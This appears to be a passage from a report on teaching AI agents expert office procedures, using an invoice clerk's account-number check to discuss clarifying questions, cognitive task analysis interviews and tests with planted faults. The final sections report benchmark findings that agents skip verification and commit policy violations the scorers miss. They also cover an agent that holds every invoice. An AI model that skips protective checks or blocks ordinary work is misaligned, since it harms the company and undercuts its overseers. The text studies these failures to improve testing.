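A question can also mislead by what it leaves out. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) models how people judge a robot's knowledge from its questions. If a robot offers several ways to carry dishes, each at a different height, people are likely to conclude that it is unsure about height. If the options all use the same height, they may assume the robot already knows the right one. Likewise, if an agent shows a clerk only example invoices with matching account numbers, the clerk could assume that it knows what to do when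 the numbers differ.

Models that write the questions can also miss something important. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) compared questions written by a model with questions written by people and found them broadly similar, but the model's question about choosing project partners left out a crucial consideration that an expert would have included. So it makes sense to finish by asking the clerk what else the agent should have asked about.

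### When a question is worth its cost

Experts have limited time, so an agent should ask only when the answer could change what it does. Suppose the model that drafts the skill file thinks there is a probability p that opening the old invoice is a protective check. If the agent drops a real check, it saves 1 unit of effort and loses 5 to fraud, for a net loss of 4 units per invoice. If it keeps a useless step, it loses 1 unit. The expected loss is therefore 4p if it drops the step and 1 − p if it keeps it. The agent would choose the smaller loss, and a correct answer would remove it:

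value of asking = min(4p, 1 − p)

The two losses are equal at p = 0.2, where the answer saves 0.8 units per invoice. If asking the question takes 20 units of the clerk's time, the answer saves that much after 20/0.8 = 25 invoices.

| Probability that the step is protective | Best choice without asking | Value of asking, per invoice | Invoices needed to repay 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Drop it | 0.08 | 250 |
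| 0.2 | Either | 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | Keep it | 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.9 | Keep it | 0.1 | 200 |

Because mistakes in one direction do four times as much harm as mistakes in the other, the best step to ask about isn't the one with even odds. How often a step occurs also matters. The clerk sorts the supplier list only once each morning, so even with the same stakes per use, the benefit of asking about it would take 25 mornings to make up for the burden of the question.

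More generally, if wrongly dropping a step costs D and wrongly keeping it costs K, the value of asking peaks at

DK / (D + K), when p = K / (D + K)

This is always less than K. Asking whether the check is necessary can't save more than 1 unit per invoice, however bad the harm, because the agent can always keep the check. When the harm is severe, the agent should keep the check until it has a reliable answer.

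Keeping the check only helps if the agent knows how to do it. An agent that just opens and closes the old invoice still loses an average of 5 units per invoice to fraud. Asking the expert what to compare, and what to do if the numbers differ, would prevent that loss, so a 20-unit question would break even after four invoices. The agent should therefore usually ask "What would you do if these didn't match?" before "Do I need this step?"

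### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the clerk's answer is correct. Suppose instead that the clerk is right nine times out of ten, whether the step is protective or useless. At p = 0.2, an agent that follows the answer still has an expected loss of 0.16 units per invoice, so asking saves 0.64 units per invoice and breaks even after about 31 invoices. At p = 0.9, asking saves nothing, because even if the clerk called the step useless, there would still be a 50% chance that it was protective, and the agent should keep it.

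The probability p is also only a guess from the model that wrote the draft. If the model misinterprets a check and assigns it a 2% chance of being protective, the agent may drop the check without asking about it.

Averages are misleading when a harm can't be undone. In an average, one loss of 1,000 units counts the same as a thousand losses of 1 unit, but a single large payment to a fraudster could put a small company out of business. Deleting the only copy of a file or sending private data to the wrong person can also do permanent harm. For steps like these, a company might sensibly require a question to the expert even when the expected loss it prevents is smaller than the burden of asking.

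Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), however, show in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that an assistant can do better by acting without asking first when the user can easily correct it afterwards. This makes sense for naming a spreadsheet but not for making a payment. The researchers also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often when they reasoned more, so developers can't rely on extra reasoning to make an agent ask more.

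*Value of Information* (2026) applies the same logic to a whole conversation. The agent estimates how much each possible question would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the question with the highest score. It stops when no question scores above zero.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that some interruptions harm people's work more than others, and that people need time to recover from badly timed ones. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention. An agent can sometimes look for the missing information itself, which saves the person's time for something else, or do other work while it waits for an answer. The invoice agent could put one suspicious invoice on hold, pay the rest, and save its questions for the end of the morning.

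### Finding the uncertain steps

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot choose its questions by looking at what varies between demonstrations. In their example, someone shows a robot how to carry coffee and always keeps the cup upright, but passes a laptop at different distances each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot compares the variation in each feature with what it would expect from someone attending to that feature. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. In simulation, it generally learned the right reward from fewer extra demonstrations than a robot that asked about random features.

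In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations after the robot had named a feature it was uncertain about, after it had shown its current behavior, or with no guidance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the learned behavior rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and fell by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two conditions. The gain depended on giving the named feature extra weight in the new demonstrations, and without that weighting, quality fell in this condition too. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the remaining differences could have been due to chance.

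Having the robot name the feature didn't measurably reduce people's workload. Five people preferred this, five preferred to see the robot's behavior, and two preferred no guidance. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results don't show what happens when it asks about the wrong one.

The agent might choose better questions by looking for steps whose results the clerk never uses later in the task, rather than steps that vary. The clerk opens the old invoice every time but copies nothing from it, and sorts the list every morning but never returns to it. Because neither step varies, an agent relying on variation would assume the clerk cares about both and ask about neither. The filters in training pipelines look for similar steps and remove them. Developers could send these steps to the expert as questions, starting with the ones that come just before something irreversible,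 like a payment.

### Asking during the demonstration

An agent can also ask while the expert is still working. *APPINITE* (Li, Labutov and colleagues, 2018) is an early system that does this on Android phones. A user who taps a restaurant in a list might want the nearest one, the cheapest, or the second result. APPINITE holds back the tap and asks the user to explain the choice. If the explanation fits two restaurants, it highlights both and asks for another criterion. It asks before the tap takes effect so that the user can still see the list while explaining the choice. It doesn't ask when a tap has only one sensible meaning.

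Six people tried it on 20 choices each, and the system understood the intended criterion on the first attempt in 106 of 120 cases. Rewording fixed the others. But the experimenter had told people which criterion to use each time, so the study tested whether they could express a reason, not whether they could identify their own. The system also couldn't handle conditions such as "if the flight is shorter than 4 hours", so it couldn't have handled a rule like "if the numbers differ, don't pay". Current language models can easily represent such a rule.

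In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025), people volunteer what matters instead of waiting to be asked. Before showing a robot arm a task, they stick small tagged cubes on the relevant objects, and they describe what they are doing as they demonstrate it. During training, the robot uses the tags and words to learn which parts of the camera image to rely on, and it works without them afterwards.

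Ten students taught the arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each spent five minutes using the markers and speech, giving about nine demonstrations, and five minutes without them, giving about eleven. The researchers then trained one robot for each condition on seven minutes of pooled demonstrations. The robot trained with markers and speech succeeded in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for ordinary behavioral cloning. The explanations evidently helped more than the extra demonstrations did. However, the study covered only one task, and eight of the students had interacted with robots before.

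Dai and colleagues warn that people may forget an important object or mention an irrelevant one, and suggest the robot could remind them. In office software, the clerk might click on the two account numbers to mark them. This would show the agent where to look, but not what to do when the numbers differ.

### When behavior reveals more than answers

Asking experts to explain their actions doesn't always work better than inferring the reasons from what they do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared two guides to responding to children's mistakes in mathematics. One was a three-step framework from earlier interviews with expert tutors. GPT-4o wrote the other after reading tutoring conversations and working out what the experts were doing. The researchers gave people with no experience of tutoring mathematics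 one of these guides, a guide that GPT-4o wrote without the conversations, or no guide. People given the guide based on the conversations responded more like the experts than people given the framework from the interviews. The guide based on the conversations also helped GPT-4o write better responses.

The conversations showed GPT-4o how novices and experts had each responded to the same mistakes, so it could look for what the experts did differently. Screen recordings rarely allow this comparison. The advice mainly captured how the experts communicated, which is visible in every reply they write. But a clerk's response to a wrong account number may not appear in any recording, so even a model that is very good at reading behavior would have to ask the clerk about it.

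## Cognitive task analysis

A question about a particular step only helps if somebody already suspects that the step matters. Cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods, starts from a whole case instead. The expert goes back through the case while the interviewer looks for places where skill made a difference. *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)* (Militello and Hutton) describes the aim as identifying the mental demands of doing a task well. According to a review cited in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026), there are more than 100 such methods.

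### What a list of steps leaves out

Traditional task analysis records what people do and in what order. Militello traces cognitive task analysis to the 1970s, when machines were taking over physical and repetitive work and leaving people with the parts that depend on judgment. An observer can see very little of that judgment. Decision research didn't help much, because it mostly tested students on well-defined laboratory problems.

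The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fireground commanders, who direct crews at a fire. The commanders rarely reported considering more than one option. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, explain this with a model in which an expert recognizes a situation as typical. The expert then knows what they can achieve, what to watch for, what should happen next, and what people usually do about it. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out the usual response and adjusts or rejects it if needed. One commander had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass. He thought of the standard harness, realized it wouldn't work, rejected a second piece of equipment, and then settled on a ladder belt, without ever comparing two of them side by side.

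Someone who chose without comparing options can't honestly explain the choice by listing its advantages. The reasons lie in what made the situation look typical and what would have made it look wrong. When the clerk recognizes the account number, the invoice looks typical and the clerk pays it without deliberating. A list of steps would include opening the old invoice, but a cognitive task analysis should add the cue (the two account numbers), the decision that depends on it, the clerk's alternatives, and how a beginner would get it wrong.

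### The critical decision method

*Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes the best-known of these methods. The method builds on J. C. Flanagan's 1954 technique for collecting accounts of critical incidents, and adds questions about what the expert perceived and how they judged it.

The interviewer and the expert first choose a real incident in which experience mattered and a less experienced person might have failed. Klein and MacGregor usually look for one from the past three months, though they found that people remember dramatic incidents well even after a year or more. They also look for mistakes, which reveal how people use their knowledge.

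For the clerk, this first step draws on evidence that a recording would probably miss. At a rate of one fraud in 200 invoices, a clerk who has handled 4,000 has seen about 20 fraudulent ones. The clerk may have missed some of them, but this step only requires remembering one.

Next, the expert tells the whole story while the interviewer mostly listens. The two then build a timeline of what happened, what information was available at each moment, and what the expert did. This exposes gaps and contradictions, and going over the events again tends to bring back details. If the screen was recorded during the incident, software could draft most of the timeline in advance.

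The interviewer then marks the decision points, moments when the expert could have acted differently, even if the alternative never occurred to them. At each one, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they were trying to achieve, and what someone with less experience might have done. The interviewer finishes with what-if questions. In a study of wildland firefighters, Klein and MacGregor found it particularly useful to ask what might have happened if the expert had not taken an action. The answers revealed what the firefighters expected and why they had acted.

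Here is how such an interview might go with the clerk. The answers are invented.

| Purpose | Interviewer | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an incident | "When did an account number last give you trouble?" | "November. Denby's invoice had a new one." |
| Build the timeline | "What did you do?" | "Put it on hold and rang them. They knew nothing about it." |
| Find the cues | "What made you stop?" | "The last four digits. And they wanted it paid that day, which they never do." |
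| Find the alternatives | "What else could you have done?" | "Replied to the email. But I'd have been writing to the thief." |
| Find likely errors | "What might a new clerk have done?" | "Rung the number on the invoice." |
| Ask what if | "What if you hadn't opened the old invoice?" | "It would have gone through. The program only checks that the account exists." |

The clerk has now supplied a second cue, the unusual hurry, which nobody would have known to ask about.

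The method's developers acknowledge that it has weaknesses. Klein and MacGregor found it particularly hard to elicit the cues behind quick recognition, because people are barely aware of them. They also warn that vivid events come to mind more easily than common ones, which can bias an expert's choice of incidents. The clerk may remember the fraud but forget the suppliers who changed banks. If one invoice in 50 has a new account number for an innocent reason, as in the earlier example, such cases are four times as common as fraud. An agent that learned only about the November fraud might accuse honest suppliers.

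### The afternoon hold

The critical decision method suits unusual events, but most office work is routine. Klein and MacGregor themselves recommend ordinary task analysis for routine cases. However, the clerk's delay in paying large invoices is routine, and an agent still needs to know the reason for it.

*Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* addresses a similar problem in anesthesia. The researchers showed experts scenarios of normal but complicated situations, drawn from earlier observations, rather than asking them to recall a critical incident. Each scenario came with a chart of which tasks were under way at each moment. An interviewer could make the same kind of chart from a recording of the clerk's morning. The large invoices would stand out because they sit untouched until after lunch.

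If asked why, the clerk might only say, "The big ones go in the afternoon." The yes-or-no cases about the manager and the money wouldn't help, because a clerk following a habit would answer "wait" every time.

Asking about a particular occasion works better. Suppose the interviewer asks, "Do you remember the first time you held one back?" The clerk replies, "My first week. I sent one up at nine and it just sat there. Ruth had to approve anything over ten thousand, and she only worked afternoons." The interviewer then asks what would happen if the clerk sent one up at nine tomorrow. The clerk says, "Ruth left two years ago. Tom's in from eight. I suppose he'd just approve it."

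The hold is an incidental habit whose reason no longer applies, like sorting the supplier list. But the approval it was meant to wait for is still a protective check. The approval happens on someone else's screen, so the clerk's recording doesn't show it. An agent that attributed the delay to preference might pay a large invoice at nine without asking anyone. An agent that learned "the manager approves these in the afternoon" would keep the check but wait for a manager who left two years ago. An agent that knew the full explanation could send the invoice to Tom at nine and pay once he approves.

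### A shorter version for people without training

Running a critical decision interview takes practice. Militello says that new interviewers struggle to find a suitable incident and often ask detailed questions before the timeline is clear, which produces a jumbled account. The US Navy wanted a method that its course designers could use without a background in psychology. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) presents three simpler interviews to meet this need, which people can use together or separately.

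The first is the task diagram, in which the expert divides the job into three to six steps and says which ones take difficult thinking. This usually takes 20 minutes or less and helps the interviewer decide where to spend the remaining time. The interviewer may overlook protective checks, because an expert who has made the same comparison thousands of times may no longer consider it difficult.

The knowledge audit replaces the single long incident with many short examples. The interviewer asks about kinds of skill that research has linked to expertise, such as noticing when something is out of place, predicting what will happen next, or knowing when a standard procedure won't work. For each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and why a beginner would find it hard. After an explosion in a row of offices, one fire commander would start by searching the places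 where people were most likely to be, while a novice would follow the training and start at the source of the explosion. The interviewer also asks when equipment could mislead someone who trusted it. The clerk might mention a green tick beside the account number, which a newcomer takes to mean that the supplier owns the account.

In the simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared case and then identifies its main events. For each event, the interviewer asks what the expert would do, what they think is happening, which cues led them to that view, and what errors a beginner might make. Militello and colleagues found that the case can be on paper and unrealistic in its details, as long as it is challenging. A fake invoice with an altered account number would take a few minutes to make and would let the interviewer watch the clerk deal with a mismatch, which is better evidence than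 the clerk's prediction of what they would do.

The results go into a table with columns for the difficult parts of the job, why they are difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies experts use.

Militello and colleagues tested the three interviews with 23 graduate students who knew nothing about the work they were studying. Twelve interviewed fire commanders, and 11 interviewed Navy technicians who identify threats from radar and other electronic signals. All the students took a two-hour introduction to cognitive task analysis. About half then had six hours of training in the new interviews, and the others made up their own questions. Each student led one interview, watched another, and wrote training materials from the two.

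The students with the extra training collected the right kind of material. About 93% of the items in their tables concerned thinking rather than facts or actions. Expert judges estimated that 95% of the firefighting content and 90% of the Navy content was information that only experienced people would be likely to know. However, they rated 92% of the firefighting learning objectives as accurate but only 54% of the Navy ones. Militello and colleagues suspect that technical vocabulary lowered the Navy score, since the judges could sometimes tell what a student had meant despite the wrong wording. An agent reading a skill file with similar errors might not work out the intended meaning, and could search for a menu that doesn't exist.

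The two groups differed little, and individual students varied so much that small differences would have been hard to detect. The group that made up its own questions had also seen the blank table during the introduction, and some of them may have used it to plan their interviews. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the exact questions matter. It may be enough for interviewers to know that they are looking for cues, difficulties and errors, which would help a small company that wants to teach an agent but can't hire a specialist.

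### How much experts leave out

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured what experts leave out when they teach without help. Three experts at the University of Southern California taught cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, on video. The researchers compared what the experts said with a full list of steps built using cognitive task analysis interviews with three other surgeons.

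| Type of step | Steps in the full list | Average number omitted | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |
| All steps | 46 | 27.6 | 60% |

People often say that experts leave out about 70% of what they know. Two rows come close to that figure, but the share for all steps together, which can be calculated from the other three rows, is 60%. The percentage for decisions is based on only three experts and five decisions, so one more decision mentioned by one expert would have lowered it from 73% to about 67%. The study also measured what the experts said during a lesson, so some of the missing steps may have been ones they thought the students already knew, or ones that the other surgeons included as a matter of personal style.

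The experts could also recall some of the omitted steps when prompted. In interviews, the same three experts described an average of 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and 31 once the interviewer used the method's questions. An average of 15 steps were still missing.

A video of the operation could show most of the 27 actions, including ones the experts forgot to mention, but it couldn't directly record the other 19 steps, which are knowledge and decisions. A recording and an interview therefore make up for some of each other's omissions. The interview is weakest on things the expert does without thinking, which are often visible on the screen.

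### Whether the extra knowledge improves training

If interviews recover useful knowledge, people who learn from it should perform better. A meta-analysis found that training based on cognitive task analysis had a large average benefit over training whose content came from other methods (Hedges's g = 0.871). Hedges's g is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person whose training was based on cognitive task analysis did better than about 81% of the people in the other group.

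The benefit varied substantially with the type of analysis and the setting, and there were fairly few studies, so the average is a poor guide to what any one company should expect. At a children's hospital, Militello's team used critical decision interviews to design training in recognizing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She reports that the training improved both recognition and patient outcomes, though she is describing her own team's work.

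These results come from human learners, who bring common sense to a lesson and can ask when something is unclear. An agent might benefit less than they do, because it can't fill the remaining gaps as well, or more, because it won't have years of practice to pick up what the lesson left out.

### Time, interviewers and disagreement

A critical decision interview can take up to two hours to cover a single incident. For surgical procedures, *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends an analysis that typically involves more than 15 experts and takes three to six months. That much effort is reasonable for an operation that thousands of surgeons perform, but hard to justify for the way one company processes its invoices.

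Whether a shorter effort is worthwhile for the clerk depends on what it changes. The comparison took about ten seconds in the think-aloud transcript, so one unit of effort is roughly ten seconds of the clerk's time, and a two-hour interview takes 720 units. If the interview turns an agent that pays without checking into one that compares the numbers properly, it saves 4 units per invoice and makes up for the time spent after 180 invoices, or nine mornings with 20 invoices each. If the interviewer's preparation and write-up triple the effort, it takes 27 mornings. A short question about what the clerk would do if the numbers differed would make up for its time much sooner. The long interview is worth the extra time only if it reveals something nobody knew to ask about, like Ruth's working hours.

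The result also depends on who does the interviewing. In their workshops, Militello and colleagues saw some people master the techniques quickly while others needed a lot of individual help. They also found it hard to measure whether different interviewers get the same answers. Two raters who sorted items from the students' tables into broad categories agreed 74% to 81% of the time. But the researchers gave up trying to count how often two students had discovered the same thing, because nobody could say consistently whether entries like "look of the smoke" and "color and movement of smoke" matched. On an informal reading, most of the students' lists were not identical.

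Experts' accounts of their own experiences are more stable. Militello cites research in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after the first interview. This suggests that the interview produces consistent accounts, but people can also repeat an inaccurate memory consistently.

Interviewing several experts fills some of the gaps. If each surgeon in the cricothyrotomy study missed 15 of the 46 steps, and their omissions were unrelated, the chance that all three missed a given step would be

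(15/46)³ ≈ 3.5%,

which is fewer than two steps in the whole list. The real number is probably higher, because experts are likely to have stopped noticing the same steps. Militello and colleagues generally recommend three to five experts.

Choosing which experts to interview isn't simple. Klein and MacGregor point out that the most skilled people are often too busy, that rank and years of service are unreliable signs of skill, and that experts may not want to contradict one another. That reluctance is a good reason to interview them separately.

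Experts can disagree because they work in different conditions, so an analyst should not simply keep the majority's answer. In the study by Militello and colleagues, two Navy instructors agreed only 34.2% of the time about how important the students' changes to a training manual were. They turned out to have served on different types of ship, and each could have been right about their own. Similarly, if one clerk phones suppliers about a new account number and another goes straight to the manager, the interviewer should find out whether they handle different suppliers before choosing one rule. A majority vote could also discard the most valuable answer if only one of the clerks has ever dealt with a fraud.

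### Language models as interviewers

Militello and colleagues asked in 1997 whether parts of the analysis could be automated, or whether experts could interview themselves. A language model looks well suited to some of the work because the questions are mostly standard, the answers go into a table, and the model has enough technical vocabulary to avoid many of the Navy students' errors. It could also process the recording before the interview and choose decision points to ask about.

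The same background knowledge could also cause a model to ask leading questions about fraud, so it would need to first ask what happened and only then suggest why.

Models have coded think-aloud transcripts and interviewed people about their lives, but there don't appear to be published tests in which a model and a trained analyst interview the same experts, or in which agents work from the results.

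Cognitive task analysis has traditionally relied on small samples, but larger studies are possible. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues adapted the interviews for 102 anesthesiologists who had worked through simulated emergencies.

Cho and colleagues prefer to rely less on interviews. They argue that all such methods depend on experts' ability to put their reasoning into words, and that a model can find the same knowledge in what experts do. Their results with mathematics tutors support this where the behavior is on record. The clerk's afternoon hold is a harder case because a model could study the clerk's behavior for months and never learn about Ruth, who left before the recordings began.

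### A decision table for the invoices

After the interviews, someone has to write down the answers in a form an agent can use, as in the table below for the clerk. The last column describes what happens if the decision is wrong, which helps the agent judge how careful to be.

| Cue | Decision | Reason | Exception | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account number differs from the one on the last paid invoice. | Put the invoice on hold and phone the supplier on the number in the company's records. | Someone may have swapped the account number. | The supplier is in the locked record, so the program ignores the number on the invoice. | A fraudulent payment loses 1,000 units. |
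| The supplier confirms a new account by phone. | Update the records and pay. | Honest suppliers change banks. | The call went to a number from the invoice, so it proves nothing. | Refusing delays an honest supplier; accepting a false confirmation loses 1,000 units. |
| The invoice is for more than 10,000. | Get approval before paying. | A second person has to agree to large payments. | None known | The company makes a large payment that nobody authorized. |
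| A large invoice arrives in the morning. | Send it for approval immediately. | The old hold suited an approver who worked only afternoons and has left. | The current approver is away, so the invoice waits. | Holding it needlessly delays payment by a few hours. |
| The supplier list is unsorted. | Leave it. | The sorting made up for a missing search box in the old program. | None known | Sorting wastes a little time and leaves an extra file. |

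The recording alone suggested one rule, which was to leave large invoices until the afternoon. The table replaces it with two rules because only the approval still matters, not the delay. "None known" is more useful than an empty cell because it shows that somebody asked. If Tom goes on leave and no deputy has been named, no exception allows the agent to pay, so it should wait and ask.

Most of the table still depends on one clerk's memory. Tom can confirm his working hours in a single message, but the clerk's account of why the hold began would be harder to check because it is based on something that happened in the clerk's first week.

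## Testing a recovered reason

A company can test a reason even if it rests on one person's memory, as long as the reason is specific enough to predict when behavior should change. If the clerk compares account numbers to catch fraud, they should skip the comparison when a swapped number could do no harm, and verify the account another way when there is no old invoice to compare. A vague reason like "to make sure everything's right" can't be tested because it fits whatever the clerk does.

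Testing the clerk gives evidence about whether the reason is correct, and giving the agent the same test shows whether it acts on that reason.

### Changing the condition

De Haan and colleagues used interventions to find which features caused an expert's actions. A tester can intervene in the same way on the condition stated in a reason. The expert could have opened the old invoice for at least three reasons, and testing with two kinds of supplier is enough to tell them apart.

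| Reason for opening the old invoice | Supplier in the locked record | New supplier with no earlier invoice |
|---|---|---|
| To catch a swapped account number | Skips the step and pays | Confirms the account some other way, such as by phone |
| To see how the last payment was labeled | Skips the step and pays | Makes up a label and pays |
| Habit | Opens the old invoice anyway | Looks for an old invoice, finds none and pays |

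The skipped check that favored fraud over enjoyment by about 41 to 1 couldn't rule out the label explanation, but the new supplier can.

The tester shouldn't tell the agent what has changed; the agent has to notice the difference on the screen. In *Work2Skill*'s changed tasks, by contrast, the instruction stated the new requirements.

If the clerk phones new suppliers but the agent pays them without calling, the reason is probably right, but the agent isn't using it. The result is harder to interpret when the clerk's behavior doesn't change. The clerk may have a different reason, may not have heard about the locked record, or may be following a habit whose reason no longer applies, like the afternoon hold. In that last case, the company would want the agent to follow the reason instead of the clerk.

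### Planting the rare fault

If one invoice in 200 is fraudulent, a tester would have to wait for about 4,000 invoices to see 20 real frauds. The tester can instead plant 20 wrong account numbers in a copy of the payment program in an afternoon, and no money is lost if one is missed.

Suppose the agent catches all 20. If its true catch rate is p and each invoice is an independent trial, the chance of a perfect result is p²⁰. The lowest catch rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

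p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

A perfect score therefore supports a catch rate of only about 86% or more. The table gives the same limit for other results.

| Planted faults | Caught | Catch rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 78% or more |
| 20 | 20 | 86% or more |
| 59 | 59 | 95% or more |
| 299 | 299 | 99% or more |

Whether 86% is good enough depends on how much the company could lose to a missed fraud. An agent that misses 14% of frauds loses an average of 0.14 × 5 = 0.7 units per invoice, plus 1 unit for the comparison, for a total of 1.7. Without checking, it would lose 5. Twenty planted faults are enough to show that the check is worth making, but they are weak evidence for trusting the agent with a payment that could bankrupt the company.

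The calculation also depends on the planted faults resembling real ones. If every planted invoice has an obviously wrong account number, the result is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a fraudster who changes two digits and adds a new phone number. The agent might also be reacting to another difference in the planted invoices, such as a slightly different layout. Testing it on pairs of invoices that differ only in the account number would rule that out.

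An agent that refuses to pay any invoice would catch all 20 faults, so the test also needs ordinary invoices, including some from honest suppliers who have changed banks. If the agent wrongly holds a fifth of the ordinary invoices and each hold takes 5 units of someone's time, the false alarms take an average of 1 unit per ordinary invoice, as much as the comparison itself.

### Removing the step

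Another way to find out what a step does is to leave it out and see what breaks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) applies this idea to benchmark tasks in a command-line terminal. It divides a long task into segments, each with a key step and a set of automatic checks, V. If e is the state before segment s, and σ̃ is the solution to that segment without its key step, the checks should satisfy

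V_s(e_{s−1}) = 0 and V_s(σ̃_s(e_{s−1})) = 0

where 0 means that at least one check fails. The first condition ensures that an agent can't pass by doing nothing, and the second that it can't pass without the key step. The researchers replay finished tasks with parts removed to record how often both conditions hold.

On the invoices, removal gives a misleading answer unless the tester also plants a fault.

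| Version of the procedure | Ordinary invoices | Invoice with a swapped account number |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | Pays correctly | Holds the invoice |
| Without sorting the supplier list | Pays correctly | Holds the invoice |
| Without comparing account numbers | Pays correctly | Pays the fraudster |

Every version works on ordinary invoices, so a tester who tried only those would conclude that both steps are useless. The tester needs the planted fault to tell the protective check from the incidental habit.

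Removing a step can prove that it matters, but a step may matter even if nothing breaks when it's removed. For example, sorting might help the clerk notice a supplier who is listed twice, but this would show up only in a copy that contains a duplicate. A copy also leaves out people, so removing the approval for large payments might break nothing there, even though an auditor at the real company could later find a payment that nobody had authorized.

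### Comparing several experts

Recordings of several people offer evidence, without any experiment, about whether a step is required or just a habit. The more people perform the step, the more likely it is to be required. Suppose 95% of clerks perform any given required step and 10% have any given habit. The chance that all five clerks in an office perform the step is 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% if it is required, but only 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, if it is a habit that each picked up independently.

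To make the comparison, software first has to cut each person's log into separate tasks. A raw log is one continuous stream in which a clerk might pay three invoices, answer an email and pay a fourth. *Robotic Process Mining* (Leno, Polyvyanyy and colleagues, 2021) describes stages that include filtering out irrelevant events, segmenting the log and looking for recurring routines. *Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation from Unsegmented UI Logs* (2020), from the same group, describes a method that draws a graph of which action follows which. Loops in the graph, where the person returns to an earlier action, help show where one run of the task ends and the next begins.

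Once the log is split into segments, an analyst can see that four clerks open the old invoice and one doesn't. But the same group's *Discovering Data Transfer Routines from User Interaction Logs* also identifies routines with the same effect, so that a company doesn't automate the same thing twice. That is sensible for copying data between forms. But paying an invoice has the same effect with or without the comparison 199 times out of 200, so merging the two versions could delete the check and hide the difference that someone should ask the clerks about.

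Agreement among clerks can also mislead. If one person trained all five, they may all have picked up that person's habit, and the chance of finding it in all of them rises from 1 in 100,000 to as much as 1 in 10. For example, everyone in an office might still wait for an approver who left two years ago.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a lone careful worker. People often neglect protective checks because skipping one usually has no consequences. If only 30% of clerks bother with a check, the chance that exactly one of five performs it is

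5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 36%.

For a habit found in 10% of clerks, the figure is 33%. A step that only one clerk performs is therefore about equally likely under either explanation. A planted fault would be much more informative than a larger sample of ordinary work.

Departures from the official procedure need similar care. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied hospitals where nurses scan a patient's wristband and a drug so that software can warn them of a mismatch. They found 15 types of workaround with 31 types of cause, and nurses overrode the software's alerts for 10.3% of the medications they charted. Many of the causes were practical. Nurses still had to give drugs during emergencies, when batteries died, and when patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands.

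Some workarounds also defeated the protection. Staff attached copies of patients' barcodes to carts or doorjambs, and scanning a copy doesn't confirm who is in the bed. In a screen recording, that scan would look like a normal one. Giving nurses readable wristbands can help test the reason here too. If they go back to scanning wristbands, the workaround was a response to bad ones, and an agent shouldn't learn it as part of the job.

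### What a correct final state can hide

Benchmarks could run these tests on a large scale, but many of them score only the state in which the agent leaves the software. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, provide notation that shows what this leaves out. They divide an agent's actions into reading information, writing changes and communicating with the user. The next state of the environment is

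E_{t+1} = T(E_t, A_t^W)

where E is the state, A^W stands for the write actions, and T is the rule that turns one state into the next. Reading doesn't appear in the formula. Two agents that make the same payment leave the same final state, even if only one of them compared the account numbers.

*Anchor* (2026), which tests agents on business software, grades the final state, not how the agent reached it. *ComponentBench* (2026) checks the state after the agent has committed its changes, and doesn't check whether the agent opened the right menu on the way. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) gives partial credit through weighted checkpoints, but each checkpoint is an expected final state or a finished file. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) also uses detailed final-state scoring, although its abstract lists skipping verification and guessing instead of asking the user among the agents' main weaknesses.

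End-state scoring can detect a missing check if the task contains the fault that the check is meant to catch. If one invoice has a swapped account number and the scorer expects it to remain unpaid, an agent that skips comparing account numbers will end in the wrong state. So the problem is partly the choice of tasks, which benchmark designers could fix without changing how they score.

Benchmark audits can have the same blind spot. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found that 15.3% of the 150 failure verdicts it audited were wrong, either because the scorer rejected a valid result or because the task was broken. But it didn't audit successes, which would include any run where the agent skipped a protective check and no harm resulted.

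Cao and colleagues did look at successes, using GPT-5 to review conversations from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents handle airline bookings and retail orders under a written policy. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the reported successes involved a violation that should have disqualified them. No model completed more than 24% of tasks on all four attempts without such a violation. The count includes misstating the policy to a customer or leaving a question unanswered, so many of these violations weren't skipped checks. GPT-5 was also one of the three models under review, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

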